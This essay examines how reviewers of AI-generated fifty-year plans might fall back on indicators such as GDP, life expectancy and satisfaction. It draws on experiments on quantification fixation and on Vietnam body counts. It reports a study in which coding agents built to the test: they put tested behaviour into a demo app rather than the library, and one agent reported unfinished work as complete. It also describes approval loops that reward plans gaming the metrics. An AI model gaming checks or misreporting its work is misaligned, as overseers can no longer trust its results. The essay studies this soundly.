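# Judging AI plans by measurable indicators when their outcomes cannot be pictured

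## The plan reviewer's problem and the indicators available

Judging a plan by indicators means approving or rejecting it based on its forecast effect on measured quantities, such as national income or life expectancy. Governments have long done this with roads, medicines and pollution rules, where officials can usually picture the result as well as measure it. AI systems may someday write plans whose results no reviewer can picture, and reviewers may then have only the indicators to judge them by.

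Suppose a country of twenty million people asks an AI system for a fifty-year plan. The plan is nine thousand pages long and covers new sources of energy, medicine that slows ageing and alters mood, towns laid out around kinds of work that do not exist yet, and courts and councils with no present-day counterpart. A panel, the plan reviewer, must approve or reject it. Its members can understand any single page, but none of them can say what an ordinary day in year fifty would be like, or whether they would want to live it. According to the summary page at the front, GDP per head (the value of what the economy produces divided by the population) would rise from $40,000 to $350,000 after inflation. Life expectancy would rise from 81 years to 112, and average life satisfaction from 6.4 to 8.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

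The plan leads to a transformed world, a future so changed in technology, society or biology that a present-day reviewer cannot picture living in it. If the panel therefore judges the plan by the indicators on the summary page, it is making a retreat to indicators. This is tempting and understandable, but whether it is safe depends on how closely the indicators track what people care about, and on which futures would pass on the indicators but be bad to live in.

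Something like this already happens on a small scale when developers review code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who write software using AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence. They had trouble reviewing the agents' code, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews with 17 people, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, cannot show how common this habit is. But 13 of the 17 had programmed for at least seven years, and reviewing code in their own field is surely easier than picturing a society fifty years from now.

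### Why the choice falls to people

Eric Drexler's open agency model, which he set out while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, is the fullest statement of the idea that people could choose among plans written by AI systems. The model gives separate roles to separate systems. Drexler was arguing against the familiar picture of one powerful AI agent that has its own goals, makes its plans internally and acts on them. In his model, several generative models propose plans in answer to a prompt, other systems criticise and compare the proposals, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in steps, with schedules and budgets. Independent monitoring then guides revision. The model does not specify how capable the systems are, and a very capable system could fill any of the roles. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explicitly assigns the choice among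 plans to humans, with AI advisers to point out problems and clarify trade-offs.

Much of the appeal of an open agency is that people can choose repeatedly and reject proposals, whereas they may have only one chance to set the goals of a single dominant agent. But the results also depend heavily on how well people choose, because the better the systems that carry out a plan, the more exactly the country gets what the panel approved.

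Drexler says that plan descriptions must make sense to the systems that act on them and "(with caveats)" may make sense to humans too, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Rejecting such plans deals with obscurity, but it helps less with a plan whose steps are all clear and whose overall result nobody can imagine. AI critics can tell the panel that 112 years is an optimistic forecast, or that page 4,000 contradicts page 600, but it is less obvious how they can help people who don't know whether they would want the result.

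A better reply is that the panel can approve five years at a time, review the results, and revise the plan, instead of judging year fifty now. This helps a good deal where steps are small and reversible. But someone must still decide whether the five years went well, probably using the same indicators, and by year thirty the people deciding will have grown up under the plan.

### What the common indicators measure

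GDP, or gross domestic product, is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period. The flour a baker buys is not counted separately, because the price of the loaf already includes it. If an economy sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 100 loaves at $3 the next, its GDP rises by half even though it produces no more bread. Real GDP removes the effect of the price change, so it does not grow. The summary page's figure is real GDP per head, and reaching $350,000 from $40,000 in fifty years requires growth of about 4.4 per cent a year.

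Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns would live if the death rate at each age stayed as it was in the year they were born. It summarises present death rates and does not predict how long today's babies will live.

The Human Development Index, or HDI, combines income and length of life with schooling. It is a composite index, one number formed from several indicators with chosen weights, and it draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, the view that wellbeing should be judged by what people are able to do and be. Nobody can measure that directly, so the index relies on proxies, quantities that stand in for what one cares about because that is harder to measure. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), in its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), works the sum through for Benin. Each indicator becomes a score between 0 and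 1 according to where it lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. For life expectancy these are 20 and 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years give (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. Two measures of schooling average out at 0.396. Income goes in as a logarithm, on the reasoning that each extra dollar does less for people than the last, and scores 0.550. The HDI is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

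(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

A formula like this sets exchange rates between its components. For Benin, doubling income per head would raise the index as much as adding nearly eight years to life expectancy. UNDP also caps income at $75,000 per head, so anything above that adds nothing to the index directly. Nine countries had already passed the cap in 2023, and fifty years of growth on the scale of the panel's plan would mostly happen above it.

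Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Survey organisations ask a sample of people and average the answers. The average doesn't show how much the answers differ. A country where half the people answer 9 and half answer 3 has the same average, 6, as a country where everyone answers 6.

Health agencies often measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, and being dead counts as 0. A treatment that raises a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 QALYs, the same as giving someone else two extra years in full health.

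Regulators who want to weigh lives against costs use the value of a statistical life (VSL) in cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on a policy's effects and compares the gains with the losses. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of 100,000 people who are each willing to pay $100 on average to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that cut would mean one fewer death on average, and the VSL is the total they would pay for it, $100 × 100,000 = $10 million. The VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and the EPA has considered dropping the name because people interpret it that way.

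A dashboard reports indicators separately instead of combining them into an index. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP presented one in *Counting What Counts* (2026), after United Nations member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. IISD, a policy institute, counts 31 indicators in the set. The United Nations, in *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026), calls GDP an essential measure of economic output but warns that using it alone risks an incomplete picture of progress. A dashboard avoids the hidden weights that an index uses to trade one indicator against another, but it leaves the panel to decide what to do when 25 indicators rise and six fall.

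### What speaks for the numbers

A nine-thousand-page plan is also a long argument for adopting it, and people are not good at resisting fluent argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a chatbot's smooth style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that its answer was accurate. Fluent prose has much less influence on how a reviewer judges a figure for life expectancy. Its definition is public, and anyone can recompute Benin's 0.515 from four published inputs. Reviewers can compare plans from rival systems on one scale, and an opposition party can hold the panel to the figures ten years later.

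Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for training and testing AI on this advantage. They want developers to grade a business plan by whether the business survives, and medical advice by whether the patient gets better, because an outcome, "unlike a rater, cannot be flattered". They acknowledge that somebody still has to choose which outcome counts, and that a gap remains between the outcome and its measurement. A system graded on outcomes alone would also learn to tell people useful lies, so they make honesty a separate constraint.

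Kazeev and Phan's argument is strongest for outcomes that someone has observed, but nobody has observed year fifty, so the figures on the panel's summary page are forecasts. A forecast depends on its model's assumptions, and whoever chooses them can change the result. If the system that wrote the plan also made the forecast, the panel still has to trust that system. Forecasts from independent systems would be better, and measurements taken after the first five years would be better still, so the case for indicators is strongest where the panel can proceed in steps.

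### Evidence, thresholds and targets

A flawed indicator does the least damage when people use it as one piece of evidence among several. The EPA describes cost-benefit analysis as "only one of many inputs" into a decision, alongside ethical concerns, legal consistency and whether anyone could enforce the rule. It also points out that the analysis does not account for who gains and who loses. If an official who works this way learns that an indicator is misleading, they can give it less weight.

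An indicator can also serve as a threshold. The panel might announce that it will approve any plan with a forecast life expectancy above 90 and average satisfaction above 7. The developers who took passing tests as proof were using a threshold. A threshold saves work and treats every applicant alike, but the panel can no longer reject a plan over something its indicators don't cover. People start relying on thresholds this way without deciding to. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich described four steps by which people go from measuring what is easy to measure to acting as if the rest did not exist.

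Finally, an indicator can be a target that a planner is trying to raise. By Goodhart's law, an indicator tends to become a worse measure once someone makes it a target. How much worse depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how widely and hard the planner searches for ways to raise the indicator.

A threshold that the panel uses only to screen plans can become the planner's target. If the planner's developers count each approval as a success and train the system on the record, training strengthens whatever gets the forecasts past the threshold, whether that is better lives or something else that moves the same figures. This can happen even if no one gives the system the goal of a life expectancy above 90. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop in which the weak point is the reviewer's attention. Tired overseers approve quickly, the approvals feed back into training, and the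 system learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues argue for this effect but have not measured it. It could occur without bad intent wherever plans can win approval without deserving it.

This can happen without training. In Drexler's model, generators write many plans and most are discarded. Suppose critics discard every draft the panel would reject, leaving 40 of 1,000. Some of the 40 have high satisfaction forecasts because life would be good. Others may have them because a drug would make people answer 9 to any survey. The panel sees only these 40, and a wider search would find more plans of both kinds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar forecast about easily measured goals.

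Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) report a similar case in software in *Building to the Test*. They asked two commercial coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an existing web data table as a reusable library, a set of parts that other programmers could build on. A set of 222 automated tests checked the table's behaviour through a small demonstration app. In the six runs where agents could not use the tests, they delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. The tests were available in twelve further runs, and in the eleven where agents used them, the result always passed 221 or 222.

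In seven of those eleven, however, the agent had written some or most of the tested behaviour into the demonstration app, and the matching parts of the library were unused or missing. Ma and colleagues checked this by disabling library code. When they disabled column resizing in one of these libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed, whereas the same change broke 12 of the 29 in a library that handled the resizing itself. Half of the twelve runs included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Under that instruction, the Claude agent put the tested behaviour in the library in all three of its runs, but the GPT-5.5 agent did not do so in either of the two runs where it ran the tests.

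This evidence comes from two agents on one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. It should still worry the panel because the tests were fair. A correct library would have passed all 222, just as a good future would presumably do well on life expectancy and satisfaction, yet the agents found another way to get the score. Being able to check their work against the threshold was enough to produce this behaviour, even though nobody rewarded them for approvals during the experiment. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library, but its closing report listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished and all 222 tests as passed.

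## Experiments on how people weigh numbers against words

The summary page of the panel's plan gives income, lifespan and satisfaction as numbers but describes the new courts and councils only in words. Reviewers might give the numbers extra weight just because they are numbers. Interviews are a poor way to find out, since reviewers may not know they are doing this. An experimenter can test for it by keeping the information the same and changing only which part appears as a number.

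In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give more weight to attributes shown as numbers. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and registered their predictions before collecting the data. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a hotel that cost $100 a night and had three stars out of five, and one that cost $400 and had five stars. Half the participants saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of shaded stars. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of shaded cash symbols. When the ratings were numeric, 51.6 per cent chose the more expensive, higher-rated hotel, compared with 33.0 per cent when the prices were numeric. Chang and colleagues use the term "quantification fixation" for this shift in people's choices towards whichever option does better on the attribute shown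 as a number.

Four cash symbols are perhaps vaguer than $400, so later experiments removed that difference in precision. In one, participants choosing a conference venue had a key that matched each phrase to a score, so that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. They still chose the better-connected venue 78.0 per cent of the time when connectedness was given as a number, and 60.8 per cent of the time when sustainability was.

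In another experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. When both likelihoods were in figures, 27.9 per cent chose the engineer more likely to advance, compared with 32.7 per cent when both were in words, a difference small enough to be chance. But the share rose to 44.2 per cent when only the likelihood of advancing was in figures, and fell to 21.8 per cent when only the likelihood of staying was. So the distortion came from mixing figures with words, as the panel's summary page does.

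### Parks, donations and bonuses

In the experiment closest to the panel's task, participants imagined voting on how their city should spend part of its budget, and chose between two park proposals. One scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the other had the reverse. Each participant saw one attribute as a number and the other as a bar graph. The park with the higher benefit won 84.1 per cent of votes when benefit was shown as a number and 75.0 per cent when efficiency was shown as a number. In a second version, with closer scores and a ten-second wait before anyone could vote, the shares were 85.6 and 58.0 per cent.

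Other experiments used real money. In one, 701 people, most of them in university laboratories or a shopfront laboratory in Chicago, decided which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar. When the score for finances and accountability was given as a number, 56.7 per cent chose the charity that did better on it. When the score for culture and community was the numeric one instead, 41.4 per cent chose that same charity. The gap was about twice as large among 602 adults chosen to resemble the US population, at 56.0 against 25.9 per cent. Chang and colleagues also ran a public vote through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, with $1,000 at stake. Only 236 people voted, instead of the planned 1,000. The gap was 13 points in the expected direction, just short of statistical significance.

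Most of these choices have no right answer, and the only fault is that the format changed the result. An experiment on hiring did have a right answer, because participants picked a worker and earned a bonus based on how well that worker had done on a trivia quiz. They could see each worker's scores on a mathematics game and an angles game, and the mathematics score was the better guide to the quiz. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6 per cent less than those who saw the mathematics score as a number. Relying on numbers therefore makes choices worse when the less informative attribute is the numeric one. It can also help, since statistical rules often predict better than experts do.

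### Why the numbers gain weight

People might reasonably take a figure as a hint that the attribute matters, since someone chose to measure it. To test this, Chang and colleagues showed 500 people a blank restaurant listing and asked whether cost or travel time mattered more. Some saw "$XX" for cost and a row of unshaded footprints for travel time, and the others saw unshaded cash symbols and "XX minutes". Cost mattered more to 72.4 per cent of the first group and 76.4 per cent of the second. When people actually chose between restaurants, the same change of format had changed 26 per cent of choices, so a hint about importance can explain little of that effect.

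That settles the question for restaurants, where people already know how much they care about price. But a panel that has never had to weigh life satisfaction against an unfamiliar form of self-government might well infer what matters from what the planner chose to measure.

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare. Subtracting 25 from 75 takes less work than comparing two bars or two phrases. They tested this explanation in the park experiment by giving some participants the same scores as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92. The nine-point gap reversed, with choices tipping six points the other way. When they repeated the test with different scores, reported in the *Supplementary Materials*, awkward fractions only narrowed the gap from about 34 points to 25. Ease of comparison therefore seems to explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

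People who felt comfortable with numbers showed more quantification fixation, and people who were better at working with them showed no less of it, so choosing numerate reviewers for an expert panel would not solve the problem. Replacing an exact price with a range, such as $25 to $45, didn't weaken the effect either, which suggests that printing error margins beside the forecasts would do little to help. The effect also appeared when people judged a single option. When participants saw only the more expensive hotel, 72.4 per cent would book it when its rating was given as a number, compared with 40.2 per cent when its price was. For the cheaper hotel, the format made no clear difference.

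### Numbers that nobody can judge

People tend to give less weight to an attribute that is hard to judge alone, such as an unfamiliar number, when they have nothing to compare it with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the smaller, undamaged one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect.

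Hsee then showed how to restore that weight. Students valued a CD player that held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, or one that held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. Lower distortion means better sound. Students who saw only one player offered more if it held 20 discs, while those who saw both tended to favour the one with better sound. But when Hsee added that ratings on the market ran from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent, students favoured the better sound whether they saw one player or both. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with such reversals.

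This is consistent with quantification fixation, because Chang and colleagues gave people the range of both attributes. It also suggests that the panel would rely on some indicators much more than others. A life expectancy of 112 is easy to judge, since everyone knows roughly how long people live. A Human Development Index of 0.93 means little to someone who has never seen other countries' scores. The panel can compare an average satisfaction of 8.1 with present-day countries, but may not know whether that comparison still makes sense in year fifty.

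### Answering an easier question

Psychologists have a more general account of why a number might replace a judgement. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Daniel Kahneman described attribute substitution, an idea he developed with Shane Frederick. When people face a hard question, they may answer a related, easier one that comes to mind, without noticing that they have done so.

In one test, graduate students in psychology read a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., who was orderly, dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. A third group estimated how many students each field had. The sketch was unreliable and fitted the smaller fields best, so the group judging likelihood should have favoured the larger fields. Instead, their ranking had a correlation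 of 0.97 with the resemblance ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

In another study, researchers asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students then judged their lives by their dating. This is an example of substitution. It is also a warning for the panel, because life satisfaction is one of its indicators and people's answers can depend on what they have just been thinking about.

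The panel may not be engaging in substitution when it first turns to indicators. Kahneman stresses that people who notice the switch correct their answer or abandon it, and a panel that announces it will judge by life expectancy knows it is using a proxy. But it may later forget this. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for when managers come to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Philosophers call a similar process value capture.

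*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal than on several. Pay may not be necessary, since the research behind *Surrogation*, a talk on measurement and cognitive effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation.

Jeremiah Bentley's 2019 experiment with experienced chess players, described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, followed the change over time. Players studied positions and bet on who would win. Beside each board they saw the material count, a tally of the pieces that ignores where they stand. Some positions were strong because of extra pieces and others because of where the pieces stood, but a chess engine rated both kinds about equally strong. A player who bet more on the first kind was therefore relying too much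 on the count.

The players first bet for themselves, then for a boss who would divide a bonus among them, then for themselves again. The boss saw the bets and the material counts but never the boards. Once the boss was judging them, players began to favour positions with extra pieces, and they kept doing so afterwards, when it could only cost them money. Players in a group whose boss could also read their explanations didn't do this. Both groups wrote explanations, so the difference came from knowing that somebody would read them.

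This is a reason for the panel to let reviewers defend in words a decision that goes against the indicators, though discussion alone may not be enough. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) reports that managers were less prone to surrogation when they had chosen the strategy themselves, but that deliberating about it made no detectable difference. A panel reviewing a plan written by an AI system is in the position of the managers who did not choose their strategy, unless it helped choose the plan's goals.

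### When stories outweigh statistics

People do not always give numbers more weight than words. The story of one victim draws more empathy than statistics about thousands, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that findings like this would lead one to expect numbers to have less influence. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, help explain when this happens. When a presentation stirs emotion, people tend to value things by how they feel about them and pay little attention to quantity, whereas when it is bland, they are more inclined to calculate and give quantity more weight.

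Hotel ratings, efficiency scores and bar graphs are all bland, so people probably give numbers more weight in dry comparisons between options and less beside a vivid case. This is an inference from separate experiments with different materials. If it holds, the figures on a dry summary page should dominate the panel's judgment. A planner seeking a different result could add a chapter following one family through a happy day in year fifty. The panel could picture that day, but the story would be no more reliable than the forecasts.

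### A direct test with unfamiliar societies

All this evidence comes from small, familiar choices. Most of Chang and colleagues' participants spent two or three minutes on a survey, and anyone who picked a hotel knew what staying in one is like. The words and bars also carried the same information as the numbers they replaced. In a transformed world, the unmeasured part of a plan's outcome may give reviewers hardly any information. They might then rely even more on the figures, or they might distrust the whole plan. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may avoid relying on numbers in moral choices, where putting a figure on something can feel distasteful.

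A direct test would vary how easily people can picture the outcome. Participants would choose between two plans for a society, one better for health and the other better for self-government, meaning people's say over the rules they live under. For half the participants, both plans would reform a country much like their own. For the other half, both plans would describe a society where people share memories directly and belong to groups that merge and divide every few years. Within each half, participants would see either health or self-government, chosen at random, as a score out of 100 and the other in words, with a key showing which score each phrase stood for. Participants would also rate how clearly they could imagine an ordinary day in the society, to check that the second one was harder to picture.

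For each society, the effect of numbers is the gap between the share of people who choose the healthier plan when health is given as a number and the share who choose it when self-government is given as a number. The main result is how this gap differs between the two societies. If the shares are 60 and 45 per cent for the familiar society, the gap is 15 points. If they are 70 and 40 per cent for the unfamiliar one, the gap is 30 points, and being unable to picture the outcome has doubled the effect of the numbers. Equal gaps would mean that people rely on numbers about as much whether or not they can picture the outcome. A smaller gap for the unfamiliar society would suggest that people give less weight to unfamiliar figures, as they did with the distortion ratings.

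Such a study would need 784 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the gaps. With n people per group, the standard error of that difference is at most 1/√n, and it must be no more than about 0.10 divided by 2.8.

Before they choose, participants should also say whether they feel able to judge the plans, because some may want to refuse, as the panel can. A further version could give the plan with better figures a serious defect that appears only in the prose, such as a rule that nobody may leave their group. If people notice the defect in a familiar society but approve the same rule in an unfamiliar one, that would be the most worrying form of the retreat to indicators. Officials who review real plans should also take this version, with days to read instead of minutes and a single plan to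 approve or reject.

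## The McNamara fallacy and the Vietnam record

Participants in these experiments spent a few minutes on choices that had little effect on them. The American officials who ran the war in Vietnam had years and large staffs to make decisions with lives at stake, and they also relied on numbers. The war shows what can happen to indicators once careers depend on them, although a single war cannot isolate a cause as an experiment can.

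Yankelovich described the four steps of what he called the McNamara fallacy in a 1971 speech to sales executives in New York. He named it after Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought was fine as far as it goes. They then disregard whatever is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary value. Next they presume that what is hard to measure isn't important, and finally they say it doesn't exist. He called this last step "suicide".

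Starting with what is easy to measure is not an error. Disregarding the rest is a practical error, which someone can make knowingly, to meet a deadline, without believing anything false. Concluding that the rest is unimportant is a logical error, because how easily people can measure something depends on their instruments, not on how much it matters. Concluding that the rest doesn't exist takes the same logical error further. A plan reviewer can avoid the logical error and still make the practical one. For example, if the approval form has no line for self-government, a panel member who cares deeply about it has nowhere to record that concern.

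### Counting the dead

In a war without front lines, commanders have few captured towns to mark on a map. Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers* (2024), thinks this made heavy reliance on statistics almost inevitable, and he is not sure the US military would have relied on them much less without McNamara. Still, McNamara set the tone. In 1962 the air force general Edward Lansdale reportedly told him that his list of indicators lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in, but when he learned that it meant the feelings of rural Vietnamese people, he rubbed it out because he saw no way to measure them.

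The American strategy was attrition, which meant killing communist soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Its main indicator was the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported finding after a fight. To estimate total losses, the US command in Saigon added 28 for every 100 known dead, and by 1967 it added 35, to allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again.

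Officers who reported low body counts risked their promotion. They also held field commands for only six to twelve months (Askonas, 2017, *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*), which was long enough to raise a body count but too short to show much progress in rebuilding a district. Some officers counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers, and others made figures up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that superiors would radio after a battle to demand a number, and officers would invent one to get rid of them.

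*Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts a conversation Kinnard overheard in Vietnam. A colonel said the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, were getting harder to find, and a senior general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." Kinnard later sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had commanded there. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, 64 per cent completed it, and Kinnard reported that 61 per cent considered the body count exaggerated.

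The count also did not show who the dead were. In Operation Speedy Express, one division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Officials trying to win over the rural population were furious, but the division's commander was promoted.

Even an honest count could distort how the war was fought. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to find guerrillas.

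### Grading the hamlets

From 1967 the Hamlet Evaluation System measured how far the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside. According to a *Glossary* (2024) of the system, American advisers in each district filled in questionnaires on security and on services such as schools and health care. Each of nearly 12,000 hamlets received a grade from A to E, or "VC" if the Viet Cong ran it. Grades A to C meant reasonable government control. By Moïse's figures, the share of graded hamlets in this range rose from 40 per cent in January 1967 to 81 per cent three years later.

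Officers whose careers depended on progress could influence these grades. The list of hamlets was also biased, because the government might not recognise a place as a hamlet if the communists controlled it completely, which left it out of the total. The 81 per cent figure did not show how weak government control was. Fewer than 4 per cent of hamlets had an A, the grade for places where the government had essentially eliminated the guerrillas.

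The grades covered control and services, so they could not show whether villagers wanted the government that controlled them. Officials called their overall aim pacification, but Prados notes in *The Conundrum of Pacification* that the word had no generally accepted definition during the war. Without an agreed definition, it was hard to say what the grades left out.

Still, the grades contained real information. The share of hamlets graded C or above fell from 45 to 40 per cent between January and May 1968, after the communists began the Tet Offensive, so the grades could reflect bad news. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used them and found that killings of civilians varied with territorial control much as existing theories predicted. This would have been unlikely if the grades had been mostly invented.

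### What historians have revised

Moïse argues that the overall figure for communist losses may not have been too high, although in the familiar story false body counts convinced Washington that it was winning. In this account, many deaths went uncounted because soldiers died under bombing or from disease, or because their comrades carried their bodies away, and these deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones. Askonas puts the error at no more than 15 or 20 per cent. He adds that the American command collected over 180 metrics and did not depend on the body count, though units in the field did. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* argues instead that everything depended on the body count.

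Two errors that cancel out in a national total may not cancel out for any one unit. So commanders might have known roughly how many enemy soldiers had died but still had little idea which units or tactics were working.

Some Pentagon analysts had concluded that attrition could not work. Thayer (1975), in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, collects reports from the office McNamara had built up to analyse military programmes. In May 1967 the office examined 56 firefights and found that the enemy had knowingly chosen to fight in 47 of them. An enemy who chooses when to fight can also stop fighting when his losses grow too heavy. In September 1968 the office reported that the rate of enemy attacks accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in combat deaths on both sides, while the pace of American and allied operations made little or no difference.

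About 350 copies of these reports went out each month, some to the White House, the State Department and the CIA. Their pessimism therefore reached people who could have acted on it, though this doesn't explain why the strategy continued. McNamara himself had lost confidence earlier. In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam* (1966), a secret memo to President Johnson, he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon".

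The evidence that officials rejected unwelcome figures is clearer. In October 1963 State Department analysts showed that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics McNamara trusted. He was furious, and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. In 1967 intelligence analysts were moving towards an estimate of well over 400,000 for total enemy strength, but the press had been told 297,000. Senior commanders feared the headlines, and the command dropped the militias and political organisers from the total, which was 235,852 that October. When the Tet Offensive began in January 1968, the command counted 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501.

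### Where the failure lay

Some of the best evidence against attrition came from counting firefights and attacks, so the failure lay partly in what was measured, not in measuring itself. Attrition could succeed only if enemy losses exceeded replacements, but the body count covered only losses. Wohlstetter (1968), in *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*, thought the deeper error was that Washington kept asking how many troops to send and how much to bomb instead of what the effort was for. It could have tried to protect villages while a workable government took root, but it mostly hunted enemy units. Even a perfect body count would not have helped it choose between those aims.

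Commanders used the same figures to assess the war, judge officers for promotion and brief the press, so the people who produced them had reasons to falsify them. These incentives explain many of the false figures, but accurate figures would not have saved the strategy, because its success depended on whether the enemy was willing to keep fighting.

Alain Enthoven, who ran the analysis office, thought that disappointing results had usually come from too little analysis. He was defending his own work, but his *Oral History Transcript* (Enthoven, 1968) gives a good example of what he meant by analysis as "the servant of judgment". The army had argued that a missile defence would protect American cities, but it used intelligence forecasts of Soviet forces that assumed the United States would have no such defence. Nobody had pointed this out. When the analysts recalculated with and without a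 Soviet response, they found that the response made an enormous difference to the results, while most of the points in dispute made little. They did not try to calculate the likelihood of a response, but left the secretary to judge it. The panel could likewise ask for its satisfaction forecast with and without the assumption that contributes most to it.

### Why institutions turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust their personal judgment. French state engineers in the nineteenth century had enough standing to rely on their judgment. But the US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and harbours against objections from railways, power companies and rival agencies, so it developed uniform rules for comparing costs and benefits. Although someone has to choose the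 rule, a figure it produces looks less like one official's preference.

Enthoven's account fits this. He called clear analysis a defense secretary's "only effective line of defense in the political arena", and his civilian staff could hardly claim to know more about combat than the generals they were challenging. The panel would have even less authority. Few citizens would accept a fifty-year plan just because a handful of strangers felt it was right, so the panel's members would want the summary page to defend their decision as well as to inform it.

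Porter explains why officials need figures they can defend. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned with how such figures change people's values. In value capture, a person or group starts with a rich value, meets a simplified public version of it, often a number, and begins to reason from that version instead. Someone might take up exercise to feel well and end up chasing a daily step count. Nguyen points out that institutions need measures that mean the same thing in every office, so they strip out details that matter only in a particular life or place, as when a family's sense of whether the road is safe at night becomes part of a hamlet's C rating.

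Vietnam is mixed evidence for value capture. Schwarzkopf knew the counts were false, and HistoryNet quotes General Frederick Weyand as saying he "didn't care a hell of a lot" about his own division's body count. Both men kept their own idea of success, so career pressure can corrupt an indicator without changing what people value. Value capture would be harder to undo because removing the pressure would not restore the old value, much as the chess players kept overvaluing extra pieces after their boss stopped judging them.

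### What unmeasured considerations can hide

Leaving decisions to judgment has its own dangers. Enthoven saw explicit criteria as a protection against the "parochial interests" of the armed services and their allies in Congress. In 1961 the navy presented a careful case for more missile submarines without mentioning the air force, which held most of the strategic nuclear weapons. Coal producers and railways wanted tighter limits on oil imports, saying this would help employment in Appalachia, a coal-mining region. Enthoven's economists found that each extra job would cost electricity users at least $12,000 a year. The jobs mattered, but there were cheaper ways to help the region.

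Appeals to unmeasured qualities can also hide prejudice. The sociologist Jerome Karabel has documented that Harvard, Yale and Princeton began to weigh applicants' "character" in the 1920s, largely to admit fewer Jewish students. A panel member who objects to the plan's new courts might likewise be protecting the legal profession, or might just find the people of year fifty strange. The panel should still hear such objections, but it can ask whoever raises one to say who would be worse off and to apply the same objection to rival plans. Because of quantification fixation, the panel may disregard objections made in words unless it makes a point of considering them.

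### When nobody can name what is missing

The panel could follow Yankelovich's steps. It has no figures for the new courts and councils, so it might set them aside to keep to its timetable. After several plans, members might assume that courts make little difference, and new members would learn the job without hearing about the courts. To prevent this, the panel could keep a written list of what the indicators leave out, as regulators sometimes do with effects they cannot value in money, and discuss it before every vote.

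But a list can include only what somebody can name. Lansdale could name the villagers' feelings, and officers in the field knew that the counts were false. Nobody has lived in year fifty, though, and its councils might give people something, or take something away, that nobody can name today. The panel would leave it out without deciding to, so no member would have a chance to object.

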